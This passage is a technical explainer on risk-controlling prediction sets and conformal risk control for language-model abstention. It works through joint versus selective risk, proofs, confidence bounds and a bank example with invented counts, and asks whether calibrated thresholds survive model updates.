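# Risk-controlling prediction sets for language model abstention, and whether their guarantees survive a change of model version

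## What it means for a language model to abstain with a guaranteed error rate

Language models get some questions wrong, and a wrong answer often reads as smoothly as a right one. One remedy is abstention, in which the system declines to answer a question instead of giving the model's answer. Some of the withheld answers would have been right, so a user needs a rule for when to abstain and some assurance about the errors that remain. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that provides both. The method uses a sample of labelled questions to set the rule so that, with high probability, the error rate on future questions stays below a level the user chooses.

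A bank might use a language model to answer customers' questions on its website. For each answer, the system computes a confidence score, which should be higher when the answer is more likely to be right. If the score is at least a threshold, λ, the customer sees the answer. Otherwise, the system abstains and passes the customer to a clerk. Raising λ makes the system abstain more often. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) mentions a similar system, a spoken-dialogue system that routes calls to a customer representative, as a case where abstaining is often better than making a wrong prediction.

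To choose λ, the bank needs a calibration set, made up of questions that have known answers and were not used to train the model. It runs the model on them and records each question's confidence score and whether the model's answer was right. It also needs a loss, a number for how bad each outcome is. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) uses the simplest loss, which is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 if it answers correctly or abstains. The risk is the average loss over the population of questions the system might receive.

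The guarantee on the error rate covers errors as a grader counts them. For short trivia answers, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues count how many words of the reference answer appear in the model's answer. For longer answers, they have a language model rate the match from 1 to 10 and apply a cut-off.

### Two error rates

Suppose the bank tries one value of λ on 1,000 questions and gets these (invented) counts.

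| | Model's answer right | Model's answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score at or above λ: system answers | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Score below λ: system abstains | 135 | 165 | 300 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The base error rate, written μ, is the error rate if the model answered everything: 200 of 1,000, or 20%. The answer rate is the share of questions answered, 70%. Two different error rates then describe the system with abstention:

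- The joint risk is the share of all questions that are both answered and answered wrongly: 35 of 1,000, or 3.5%.
- The selective risk is the share of wrong answers among the questions answered: 35 of 700, or 5%.

The joint risk equals the answer rate times the selective risk (0.70 × 0.05 = 0.035), so it never exceeds the selective risk. A customer reading an answer would care about the selective risk, whereas a manager who counts misled customers per thousand enquiries would care about the joint risk, which is the average of the loss defined above.

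A model can lower its joint risk simply by answering fewer questions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compare two hypothetical models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Their joint risks differ by a factor of 160 (0.05% and 8%), but their selective risks differ by a factor of only 10 (1% and 10%). If the bank's system declined half of all questions at random, its joint risk would fall from 20% to about 10%, while its selective risk would stay at about 20%. Joint risk is therefore a poor measure of the quality of a model's abstentions unless the answer rate is reported with it.

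The user can set a limit on either side of this trade-off. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes between answering as much as possible with a ceiling on the selective risk and making as few errors as possible with a floor on the answer rate. Risk-controlling methods put a ceiling on the risk, so the answer rate depends on the model and its confidence score.

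### Where the confidence score comes from

Several scores are in common use, and they differ a good deal in cost.

- **Token probability.** Zhang and colleagues average the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the tokens (words or fragments of words) of its final answer.
- **Agreement among sampled answers.** Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues draw several answers to the same question and count how many of the others match the candidate, with the language model itself as judge of what matches.
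- **Semantic entropy.** The system groups sampled answers by meaning and computes the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is each group's share of the samples; the score is the entropy with its sign reversed. With ten samples, the entropy is 0 if all agree, 0.50 if they split eight to two, and 2.30 if no two agree.
- **The model's own rating.** In the version known as P(True), the model receives the question and its proposed answer in a new prompt that asks whether the answer is true, and the score is the probability of "True" relative to "False".
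- **A probe.** Here a small classifier, trained on answers already marked right or wrong, predicts correctness from the model's internal activations.

None of these scores needs to be an accurate probability of being right. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) prove their guarantee without assuming anything about the score, which they use only to rank cases. The guarantee still holds with a poor score, but the system must decline many right answers to catch the wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the model would have been wrong on the questions it declined, across nine model-dataset pairs, with the answer rate held fixed within each pair. The figure was 59% with token probability as the score and 85% with semantic entropy.

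Every score also misses some errors. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between samples cannot reveal an incorrect answer when the model is completely confident in it.

### What α and δ mean

The counts in the table come from one sample, and the bank wants to know about questions that it has not yet seen. A threshold with a joint risk of 3.5% on the sample might have a joint risk of 3% or 6% in the population. The guarantee deals with this gap by means of two numbers that the user picks in advance. The target risk α is the highest risk that the user accepts. The failure probability δ is the chance that the procedure picks a threshold whose population risk exceeds α. In symbols, with R(λ) for the population risk at threshold λ and λ̂ for the chosen threshold, the high-probability guarantee is

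P( R(λ̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Bates and colleagues suggest 10% as a representative value of δ; Geifman and El-Yaniv ran their experiments at 0.1%.

The probability in this formula refers to the draw of the calibration set. If a hundred banks with the same model and the same kind of customers each draw their own calibration set and apply the procedure with α = 5% and δ = 10%, then on average at least ninety of them get a threshold whose true risk is at most 5%. The others drew an unrepresentative calibration set, for instance one with too many easy questions, and no bank can tell from its own data whether it is among them. Once a bank has set its threshold, the risk at that threshold is fixed but unknown, and asking the model more questions does not redraw the calibration set.

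1 − δ is not the chance that a particular answer is right, and α limits the average error rate over all questions, not the rate for each question or each type of customer. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, gives the example of a predictor that errs for 10% of men and 0% of women, and notes that both groups may be unhappy to hear the error probability described as 5%. He also proves that a guarantee for every individual case is nearly worthless. If no exact case recurs, a classifier with guaranteed 95% validity for each case would have to output, on average, at least 95% of all possible labels.

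Many methods offer a marginal guarantee, which is weaker than the formula above because it only keeps the risk at or below α on average over calibration sets. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) writes this as a single probability over the calibration data and the new case together. Suppose half of all calibration sets led to a risk of 2% and the other half to a risk of 8%. The average is 5%, so the marginal guarantee at α = 5% holds even though half the calibration sets lead to a risk above 5%. The main procedure of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues carries a marginal guarantee. They also give versions that hold with high probability, reasoning that users who depend on a single calibration set usually want that.

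Both kinds of guarantee depend on an assumption about the data. Bates and colleagues assume that all questions, in calibration and in later use, are drawn independently from one distribution, so no question affects which others appear. Marginal guarantees need only exchangeable data, meaning that the joint distribution is the same in any order. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but so are questions drawn at random without replacement from a fixed pool, which are not independent because each draw changes what remains. If the calibration questions come from January and customers ask in April about a new tax rule, the data satisfy neither assumption.

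### From rejected patterns to language models

This form of guarantee predates machine learning. Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories asked the statistician Samuel Wilks for a way to make guarantees about mass-produced lots of parts, and Wilks responded with tolerance limits, publishing on them in 1941. Mosteller's encyclopedia article *Wilks, S. S.* gives an example in which, for a sample of ten from a continuous population, the probability is 0.62 that at least 80% of the population lies between the smallest and largest sample values. In the notation above, α is 20% and 1 − δ is 0.62. Tolerance regions extend the guarantee from intervals to sets of any shape.

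The idea of abstaining came from pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described a rule that rejects a pattern when its most probable class has a probability below a cut-off. For a given error rate, no other rule rejects fewer patterns. The paper also described a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. The rule assumes that the user knows the exact class probabilities, which is seldom true, and the scores listed above do not provide them.

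El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, dropped that presupposition. They adopted the name "selective classification" for classification with a reject option and asked which combinations of risk and answer rate a learner can guarantee from a finite sample. They studied the case where some available classifier makes no errors. They showed that even then, requiring zero risk can force a learner of linear classifiers to reject every input, so imperfect models are not the only reason to set a target risk above zero.

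Geifman and El-Yaniv brought the guarantee to deep networks in 2017. Given a trained image classifier, they searched for a threshold on its confidence score that would keep the selective risk below a target. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they set a target of 1% with δ = 0.1% and calibrated on about 5,000 images. On about 5,000 other images, the classifier answered 79% of the time, and 0.92% of those answers were wrong.

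A risk-controlling prediction set (RCPS) is a rule that outputs sets of answers, with a high-probability guarantee on its risk. Bates and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 by extending tolerance regions from a single loss, "the right answer lies outside the set", to any loss that cannot grow when the set grows. Abstention is a special case with only two possible outputs. When the system answers, the set contains only that answer; when it abstains, the set contains every possible answer and so always includes the right one. The loss is therefore 1 exactly when the system answers wrongly, and the method controls the joint risk. Guaranteeing the selective risk requires other tools, such as learn-then-test, which chooses a threshold by testing, for each candidate, the hypothesis that its risk exceeds α.

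Because of this double ancestry, "coverage" has two meanings. For El-Yaniv and Wiener, it is the share of cases that the classifier does not reject. For Vovk, and in the literature on conformal prediction, it is the probability that a prediction set contains the right answer. Coverage of 60% therefore indicates caution in the first sense but poor performance in the second. From here on, "answer rate" means the share of questions answered, and "set coverage" means coverage in Vovk's sense.

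### Model versions

Each entry in the bank's calibration data pairs a question with a confidence score and a mark of right or wrong, and both the score and the mark depend on the model that produced the answer. Bates and colleagues allow the model's training data to come from anywhere, but they require the calibration data and the later data to follow the same distribution. A change to the model can shift the distribution of scores and marks even if customers keep asking exactly the same questions.

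A model version is one fixed combination of weights, serving settings and prompt, and changing any of these makes a new version. The weights change when the model is fine-tuned (trained further on new examples) or replaced by a successor. Serving settings include numerical precision (the number of bits the server uses for its arithmetic) and temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into the choice of each token. Temperature directly affects any score built from sampled answers. Rewording the prompt can change both the answers and the model's ratings of them.

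Initial evidence from Zhang and colleagues suggests that these shifts can be harmful even when the model improves. They trained three models further on three question sets, optimizing only for accuracy, which rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in all nine cases. But for one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, several confidence scores became substantially worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Because they reset the threshold for each comparison to match the answer rates, we can't tell from this result how the old threshold would have performed.

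That is the bank's situation after an update. Suppose α was 5% for the joint risk, and the threshold from the table met it with 3.5%. The new version gets 150 of the same 1,000 questions wrong, down from 200, though some of the 150 may be negative flips, questions that the old version answered correctly. Its scores also run higher, so 900 answers now clear the threshold, 90 of them wrong. The joint risk is now 9%, even though the new version is more accurate. The bank could recalibrate, which means choosing a new threshold using labelled questions scored by the current version, but labels cost money and updates may arrive faster than labels do. The alternative is to use a kept threshold, one calibrated on a different version from the one now running.

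## Theory: how a risk-controlling prediction set fixes the threshold

Whether keeping the same threshold works for a new model version depends on why it worked for the old one. A short theorem about prediction sets explains why it did. Its four-step proof relies mainly on the fact that a more cautious system makes fewer errors.

### Abstention as a prediction set

Write f(x) for the model's answer to a question x and g(x) for the confidence score of that answer. At threshold λ, the system outputs a set of answers, T_λ(x):

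- if g(x) ≥ λ, the set holds one answer, f(x);
- if g(x) < λ, the set holds every possible answer.

A set of every possible answer is useless to a customer, so the bank's website would display it as a refusal. As before, the loss is 1 when the right answer lies outside the set. The full set always contains the right answer, so the loss from abstaining is 0.

Many questions have more than one right answer, so Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use a match function that takes the question into account when comparing the model's answer with the reference answer. If the task is to name a European capital and the reference answer is London, "Paris" can still count as a match.

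Bates and colleagues require the sets to be nested, meaning that a higher λ never removes an answer from a set. Suppose the bank raises λ from 0.6 to 0.8. The sets for questions that score at least 0.6 but below 0.8 grow from one answer to all possible answers. The other sets stay the same, so a question that scores 0.9 keeps its single answer and one that scores 0.5 keeps the full set.

They also require that a larger set never has a larger loss. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out that the two requirements together make the loss on every question non-increasing in λ. In abstention, a right answer has a loss of 0 at every threshold, while a wrong answer has a loss of 1 when λ is at or below the score and 0 when λ is above it. The argument relies on f(x) not changing with λ, so it would not cover a system that rewrote its answers when the threshold went up.

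Averaging over questions preserves this property, so the joint risk R(λ) never increases as λ rises. It equals the base error rate μ when λ is below every score and reaches zero once λ is above every possible score. The selective risk can rise with λ, because raising λ may remove right answers faster than wrong ones, so the next section treats it separately.

### The rule and its proof

For a single threshold picked in advance, the bank's problem is an ordinary one in statistics. It counts the calibration questions that the system would answer wrongly, divides by their total number n to get the empirical risk R̂(λ), and adds a margin for sampling error. The result is an upper confidence bound, R̂⁺(λ), which must satisfy

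P( R(λ) ≤ R̂⁺(λ) ) ≥ 1 − δ for each fixed λ.

The bank does not have a threshold picked in advance, though. It wants the lowest threshold that is safe, because a low threshold means more answers. Bates and colleagues choose

λ̂ = inf { λ : R̂⁺(λ′) < α for every λ′ ≥ λ },

where "inf" denotes the lower end of the set. In practice the bank starts from a threshold so high that the system always abstains, moves down, and stops before the bound first reaches α.

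This procedure may seem to need a correction because it examines many thresholds, and at each one the bound has a chance of up to δ of being too low. With a hundred thresholds, the chance that at least one bound is too low could be much greater than δ. The usual correction is to compute every bound at δ/100 instead of δ, which widens all the margins.

Theorem 1 of the paper shows that the remedy is unnecessary here. Suppose that the calibration questions and the future questions are independent draws from one distribution, that the sets and the loss have the properties above, that the upper confidence bound is valid at each fixed threshold, and that R is continuous. Then

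P( R(λ̂) ≤ α ) ≥ 1 − δ.

This is the high-probability guarantee that defines a risk-controlling prediction set. The proof runs as follows.

1. Let λ\* be the lowest threshold whose true risk is at most α. Nobody knows its value, but it is a fixed number that depends on the population and not on the calibration set. Because R is continuous, R(λ\*) = α exactly. (If μ is already below α, every threshold is safe and there is nothing to prove.)
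2. Suppose the rule fails, so that R(λ̂) > α. Since the risk never rises with λ, the chosen threshold must lie below λ\*.
3. The rule stops at λ̂ only if the bound is below α at every higher threshold. One of these is λ\*, so R̂⁺(λ\*) < α = R(λ\*).
4. The bound at λ\* is therefore lower than the true risk at λ\*. At any one fixed threshold, this happens with probability at most δ. ∎

Step 2 relies on monotonicity. Every unsafe threshold lies below λ\*, so the procedure can reach one only by passing λ\*, which happens only if the bound there is wrong. An error in the bound therefore matters only at λ\*, however many candidate thresholds there are. If the risk could go up and down as λ rose, unsafe thresholds might lie anywhere in the range, and the bank would have to guard against an error at each of them.

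### Tied scores

Step 1 assumes that R is continuous, which fails when many questions share the same score. For example, an agreement score based on ten further samples is a whole number from 0 to 10, so R(λ) falls in a few large steps and may jump over α without equaling it.

Bates and colleagues remark that minor modifications remove the assumption. For a finite list of candidate thresholds, λ\* becomes the highest candidate whose true risk is above α. Any unsafe threshold the rule picks is at or below this candidate, so the rule can pick one only if the bound at this candidate is below α, and hence below the true risk there. Because the candidate is fixed, this happens with probability at most δ, as before.

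Ties can also make λ̂ break the error limit when it is defined as the lower end of the range of thresholds that meet the limit. Suppose the bank is allowed up to 40 wrong answers in its calibration set, and that 30 wrong answers have a score of 10 and another 25 have a score of 9. For any λ above 9 and up to 10, the system answers only the questions with a score of 10 and makes 30 errors. The lower end of this range is 9, but at λ = 9 the system also answers the questions with a score of 9 and makes 55 errors. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) avoids the problem by assuming that the empirical risk is right-continuous, which ensures that the lower end of the range meets the limit. The bank can get the same effect by answering only when the score is strictly above λ, or by searching over whole numbers and taking the lowest one that passes, which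 here is 10.

Once the rule handles ties correctly, they reduce the number of questions answered but do not endanger the guarantee. In the example, the bank stops at 30 errors although it could have tolerated 40. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues propose a finer score to reduce this loss. They ask the model how many of the other samples match its answer, then average the possible counts, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. The score can take any value between 0 and the number of samples, but computing it requires the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold.

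### Which upper confidence bound to use

The theorem accepts any valid upper confidence bound, and the choice strongly affects how many questions the system answers. Most of the bounds rest on the same idea. Suppose the system answers k of the n calibration questions wrongly at some threshold. The probability of seeing k or fewer errors falls as the true risk R rises. The upper confidence bound is the largest R for which this probability is at least δ. A threshold therefore passes when a true risk of α would produce k or fewer errors with probability below δ.

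When each loss is either 0 or 1, the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of at most k errors in n examples is exactly P( Bin(n, R) ≤ k ). Bates and colleagues call this the most precise bound for such losses and recommend always using it. Their recommendation covers ordinary abstention, where the loss is 1 if the model answers and is wrong, and 0 otherwise.

The other bounds are worth knowing because papers on language models use them, and because some losses take values between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality in its simple form gives

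R̂⁺(λ) = R̂(λ) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

The simple formula is easy to compute by hand, and the paper presents it only as an illustration. A right-or-wrong loss with risk R has a variance of R(1 − R), which is 0.25 at a risk of 50% but only 0.0475 at 5%. The formula always allows for a variance of 0.25, so its margin is the same whether errors are common or rare.

The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound takes the smaller of two upper limits on the probability of seeing an empirical risk as low as R̂ when the true risk is R. One is a sharper version of Hoeffding's inequality, exp( −n·h ), with h = R̂ ln(R̂/R) + (1 − R̂) ln((1 − R̂)/(1 − R)). The other is the binomial probability multiplied by e, about 2.72, which makes the limit valid for any loss between 0 and 1. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues omit the factor of e. Their formula is still valid for the right-or-wrong losses they use, but the guarantee would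 no longer hold if it were applied to graded losses.

Alvarez (2024), in *A distribution-free valid p-value for finite samples of bounded random variables*, replaces the constant e with a data-dependent factor, R(n − k)/(nR − k), where k is a whole-number error count. With 1,000 questions and R = 5%, this factor is below e for 32 errors or fewer and above e for more. The bound is therefore tighter at thresholds where the error rate is far below the limit, but looser near the limit, where a search for the lowest safe threshold ends.

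Graded losses arise when an answer can be partly wrong. The bank might score a long answer by the share of its statements that are false, with 0 for abstaining. If most answers have a loss of about 4%, the average is known much more precisely than a binomial calculation suggests, and a good bound should take advantage of the low variance. The Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound does this by means of an imaginary bet. To test whether the true risk could be R, a gambler starts with one unit of money and goes through the calibration losses L₁, L₂, … in order, multiplying the money each time by

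1 − ν_j (L_j − R).

The stake ν_j is between 0 and 1, depends only on losses already seen, and is larger when those losses varied little. If the true risk is R, the game is fair, and the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by more than 1/δ is at most δ. With δ = 10%, multiplying the starting money by more than ten is good evidence that the risk is below R. The bound is the smallest R that the bet rules out this way.

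Bates and colleagues compared the bounds in simulations with a million repetitions per setting and true risks of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound was the tightest for all the graded losses they tried, and about as good as Hoeffding–Bentkus for right-or-wrong losses. They also tested the normal approximation, which adds a multiple of the standard error. It sometimes fell short of its stated confidence, especially when the true risk was small, as most users of abstention want it to be.

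All these bounds need the loss to have a known maximum. If the bank measured losses in money and a wrong answer could cost any amount, no finite sample would suffice. The same paper proves that an upper confidence bound valid for every distribution of such losses must be infinite with probability at least 1 − δ. The bank would have to cap the loss or make assumptions about its distribution.

### One thousand questions

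Suppose the bank has 1,000 calibration questions and chooses α = 5% and δ = 10%. How many of the 1,000 may the system answer wrongly at the chosen threshold?

With the simple Hoeffding bound, the margin is √(ln 10 / 2,000) ≈ 3.39 percentage points. The empirical risk must be below 5% − 3.39% = 1.61%, which allows 16 errors.

With the exact binomial bound, the bank finds the largest k for which P( Bin(1000, 0.05) ≤ k ) is below 10%. The probability is 8.1% for k = 40 and 10.6% for k = 41, so this bound allows 40 errors. Hoeffding–Bentkus allows 37, and Alvarez's bound would allow 36.

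The threshold in the bank's table had 35 errors at an answer rate of 70%. Its upper confidence bound is 6.9% by simple Hoeffding and about 4.4% by the exact binomial. A bank that used simple Hoeffding would have to reject this threshold and raise λ until at most 16 errors remained, losing many right answers as well. It would gain very little from this, because if the true risk at some threshold were 5%, the chance of seeing 16 or fewer errors there would be about one in 90 million, and the bank had asked only for one in ten.

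Monotonicity lets the bank avoid correcting for the number of candidate thresholds. If it had to correct for a hundred, each binomial probability would have to be below 0.1%, and the number of errors allowed would drop from 40 to 29. With the simple Hoeffding bound, the margin would grow to 5.9 points, which is more than α, so the system would have to abstain on everything.

The allowances for other sample sizes, with the same α and δ, are as follows. The last row is for conformal risk control, a related method with a weaker guarantee.

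| Errors allowed at α = 5%, δ = 10% | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Hoeffding | none; always abstain | 16 | 392 |
| Hoeffding–Bentkus | 1 | 37 | 460 |
| Exact binomial | 1 | 40 | 471 |
| Conformal risk control (marginal) | 4 | 49 | 499 |

With 100 questions, the bank can accept at most one error under the high-probability guarantee. The choice of bound matters much less with 10,000 questions. Bates and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that the calibration set is large enough when the upper confidence bound is within 10% of the true risk. In their simulations, this took around 1,000 questions for a target of 10%, a few thousand for 1%, and about 10,000 for 0.1%. Requiring more confidence reduces the number of allowed errors comparatively little. Cutting δ from 10% to 1% lowers the bank's allowance from 40 errors to 34.

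### Conformal risk control and the cheaper promise

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, gave a rule that keeps the expected loss at or below α, which is a marginal guarantee. For right-or-wrong losses, it picks the lowest threshold at which

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 in the numerator counts the next question as an error. With 1,000 questions, k + 1 must not exceed 50.05, so the rule allows at most 49 errors.

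The proof relies on exchangeability rather than confidence bounds. If the bank already knew how the model would do on the next question, it could pool all n + 1 questions and find λ′, the lowest threshold at which the system answers at most a share α of them wrongly. This λ′ does not depend on the order of the questions, and if the data are exchangeable, the next question is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. Its expected loss at λ′ is therefore at most α. In reality the bank does not know the outcome, so it counts the next question as answered wrongly, which can only raise the threshold. A higher threshold cannot raise the loss, so the expected loss at the chosen threshold is also at most α.

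The rule is only slightly conservative. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that, for losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss is at least α − 2/(n + 1) when scores have no ties and the questions are independent draws. For the bank, this lower bound is 4.8%. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a way to improve any valid rule of this kind, and its guarantee is also on the expected loss.

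Monotonicity is just as necessary here. Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a loss that rises and falls with λ and whose expected value can be made arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever α the user chose. To make a loss monotone, they replace each question's loss at λ with its largest loss at λ or any higher threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with smoothing the average loss, which avoids inflating every question's loss to its own worst case but has a guarantee that holds only in the limit of large samples.

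The exact binomial rule allows 40 errors, compared with 49 under conformal risk control, because it has to give a high-probability guarantee. If 49 errors are allowed, the rule goes wrong whenever the threshold with a true risk of exactly 5% produces 49 errors or fewer, which has a binomial probability of 48%. Hultberg and colleagues report the same figure for a calibration set of 500 and a target of 10%. The bank therefore has close to an even chance of running a system whose true risk is above its target under conformal risk control, compared with an 8% chance under the exact binomial rule.

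The overshoot is usually small. When scores have no ties, the true risk at the chosen threshold follows a beta distribution across calibration sets. With 49 errors allowed, the mean risk is 5.0%, and 90% of calibration sets give a true risk below about 5.9%. With 40 errors allowed, the mean is 4.1%. The bank therefore answers fewer questions, with a mean risk about 0.9 percentage points lower, to reduce the chance of exceeding its target from 48% to 8%. This seems a reasonable trade for a bank that calibrates once and then serves customers for months. A company that calibrates hundreds of separate systems and is responsible only for their combined error rate could sensibly choose the marginal guarantee and answer more questions.

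A marginal guarantee by itself permits much worse behavior than this. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (Bian and Barber, 2023) describes the extreme case, in which a share α of all data sets leads to a system that is always wrong and the rest lead to one that is never wrong, so the average error is exactly α. The paper proves that something close to this can happen with full conformal prediction, which refits the model with each new case included. It cannot happen when the calibration questions are separate from the training data, as they are for the bank. For that setting, the paper cites a result by Vovk that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate exceeds α by no more than the Hoeffding margin.

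Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also show how to turn a marginal guarantee into a high-probability one, whatever method produced it, but with a much looser limit on the risk. They split the calibration set into ln(1/δ) parts, rounded up, compute a threshold on each, and use the highest. The risk is then at most e times α with probability 1 − δ. For the bank, that means three parts and a ceiling of 13.6% instead of 5%. They left this variant out of their experiments because correcting for the factor of e would have led to a very high abstention rate.

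Snell and Griffiths (2025), in *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature*, object to the marginal guarantee on principle. They argue that a user should care about the calibration set actually observed, not an average over unobserved ones. They derive a distribution for an upper limit on the risk, given the observed losses. Its mean reproduces the conformal risk control rule, which they therefore see as ignoring the rest of the distribution. They recommend using a high quantile instead. For right-or-wrong losses with k errors, their distribution is a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, and its 90% quantile is exactly the binomial upper confidence bound. The Bayesian argument therefore also allows the bank 40 errors, and for ordinary abstention the two approaches give the same threshold but interpret the bound differently.

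### What the theorem assumes

The high-probability guarantee depends on the following conditions.

- The calibration questions and the future questions are independent draws from one distribution.
- The bank settles on the model, the confidence score and the candidate thresholds before it looks at the calibration results.
- The loss lies within known limits and never rises with λ, and the system has zero risk if it always abstains.
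- The bank decides in advance how many calibration questions to use.
- The marks of right and wrong measure what the bank wants to control.

The condition about settling on a score is easy to break by accident. If the bank tries five confidence scores on the same calibration set and keeps the one with the highest answer rate, the guarantee no longer holds, because step 2 of the proof covers the thresholds of only one score and each extra score adds another chance of error. The bank can restore the guarantee by using δ/5 for each score or by choosing the score on separate data.

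The sample size matters for a similar reason. If a bank adds newly labelled questions every week and recomputes its threshold each time, each guarantee covers only the sample size used to compute it. Hultberg and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, if the bank keeps doing this forever, the risk will exceed the target infinitely often. They derive a wider margin that covers all sample sizes at once. With the bank's α and δ, this margin allows 26 errors at 1,000 questions, compared with 40 for a single calibration. The system also has to abstain on every question until the calibration set reaches 111 questions.

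The automatic grader that marks the answers also makes mistakes, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues use conformal risk control a second time to limit them. The harmful mistake is accepting a wrong answer as right. Raising the grader's cut-off never makes this mistake more common, so the loss is monotone in the cut-off. They checked 100 answers by hand for each of two question sets. On short trivia answers the grader made no mistakes, so measured error may understate true error by (0 + 1)/101, or about one percentage point, on average. On a set with longer answers they chose a cut-off with four mistakes, which gives about five points. That is as large as the bank's entire target risk, so for long answers the quality of the grader may matter more than the choice of bound.

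None of these conditions requires the model or its score to be good, and Bates and colleagues note that the training data may come from a different distribution than the calibration data. The bank may therefore use a model trained on any text, but it must calibrate on questions like those its customers ask, with scores and marks produced by the model that will answer them.

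## Theory: guaranteeing the error rate among the questions answered

A risk-controlling prediction set limits the joint risk, but a customer who reads an answer on the bank's website cares about the selective risk. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, make this criticism of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues' method, which bounds the joint risk. They argue that the chance that an answer is right, given that the system gave one, is more useful to know because anyone can see whether the system answered.

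The selective risk equals the joint risk divided by the answer rate. If the joint risk is 5% and the system answers 60% of questions, then 5/60 = 8.3% of its answers are wrong. With the same joint risk, a quarter of the answers are wrong at an answer rate of 20%, and every answer could be wrong at an answer rate of 5%. The bank could set a joint target of 3%, which would give 5% errors among the answers if the system still answered 60% of questions. But a stricter target raises the threshold and lowers the answer rate, so the bank can't know in advance which joint target would give it that error rate.

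Xu and colleagues derive a lower bound on the probability that an answer is correct. They treat the model's accuracy on the calibration questions as its exact accuracy in the population. This ignores sampling error, so the bound is not a finite-sample guarantee. Deriving one takes more care than it did for the joint risk.

### A stricter threshold can make the answers worse

The invented figures below describe the bank's whole population of questions, per 1,000 questions.

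| Threshold λ | Answered | Answered wrongly | Joint risk | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 700 | 35 | 3.5% | 5.0% |
| 0.7 | 500 | 15 | 1.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.8 | 300 | 12 | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 8 | 0.8% | 8.0% |

The joint risk necessarily falls all the way down the table. The selective risk falls at first and then rises, because between 0.7 and 0.9 the system withholds 400 more answers, only 7 of which are wrong. The 100 answers with the highest scores include 8 very confident errors, perhaps because the model's training text repeats a popular misconception.

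Real models make confident errors of this kind. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers from a system for each question in MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. All eight first-round answers agreed on 746 questions, and the unanimous answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). A threshold on agreement can't separate these errors from the right answers, because all 746 have the same top score.

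The proof for risk-controlling prediction sets fails if the error rate among answered questions can rise with λ, because it relies on every unsafe threshold lying below λ\*, the lowest safe one. In the table, with α = 5%, λ\* is 0.6, but the higher threshold of 0.9 is unsafe. A correct bound at 0.6 therefore does not prevent 0.9 from being chosen. Conformal risk control also needs a loss that never rises with λ, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) refers readers to learn-then-test for other losses.

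Selective risk is also hard to estimate at the highest thresholds. A system that always abstains has a joint risk of zero, which gives the search a safe starting point, but its selective risk is undefined (0/0). Thresholds just below that point produce too few answers to support any conclusion.

### The number of answers is random

The first case is a single threshold that the bank fixed before it saw the calibration set. For the joint risk, the bank divides the number of wrong answers by 1,000, whatever the threshold, but for the selective risk it divides by the number of questions answered, which varies from sample to sample. One sample of 1,000 questions might contain 700 that clear the threshold, and another 685. The ordinary binomial formula assumes a fixed number of trials, so using it here needs some justification.

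Geifman and El-Yaniv supply it by treating each possible number of answers separately. Suppose that exactly 700 of the calibration questions clear the threshold. Those 700 are then independent draws from the population of questions that clear it, and the number of wrong answers among them follows a binomial distribution with 700 trials and the selective risk as its error probability. An upper confidence bound from this distribution is too low with probability at most δ. The same is true for 685 answers or any other number. Averaging over all the numbers that could have occurred gives

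P( bound too low ) = Σₙ P( bound too low | n answers ) · P( n answers ) ≤ δ.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which studies abstention in scientific reasoning, takes the same step with Hoeffding's inequality. Given n answers, the chance that the observed selective risk is off by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), so the estimate is less reliable when the system answers fewer questions. For an error of five percentage points, the bound is 6% with 700 answers, but with 100 answers it is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

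With α = 5%, δ = 10% and 700 answers, a fixed threshold passes the exact binomial test if it has at most 27 errors. The threshold in the bank's original sample had 35 errors in its 700 answers, so it fails when the limit is on selective risk, although it passed comfortably when the limit was on joint risk.

### Geifman and El-Yaniv's search

The bank also has to find a threshold. Geifman and El-Yaniv do this by binary search:

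1. Sort the calibration questions by confidence score and take the score in the middle as the first threshold.
2. Compute the binomial upper bound on the selective risk at that threshold.
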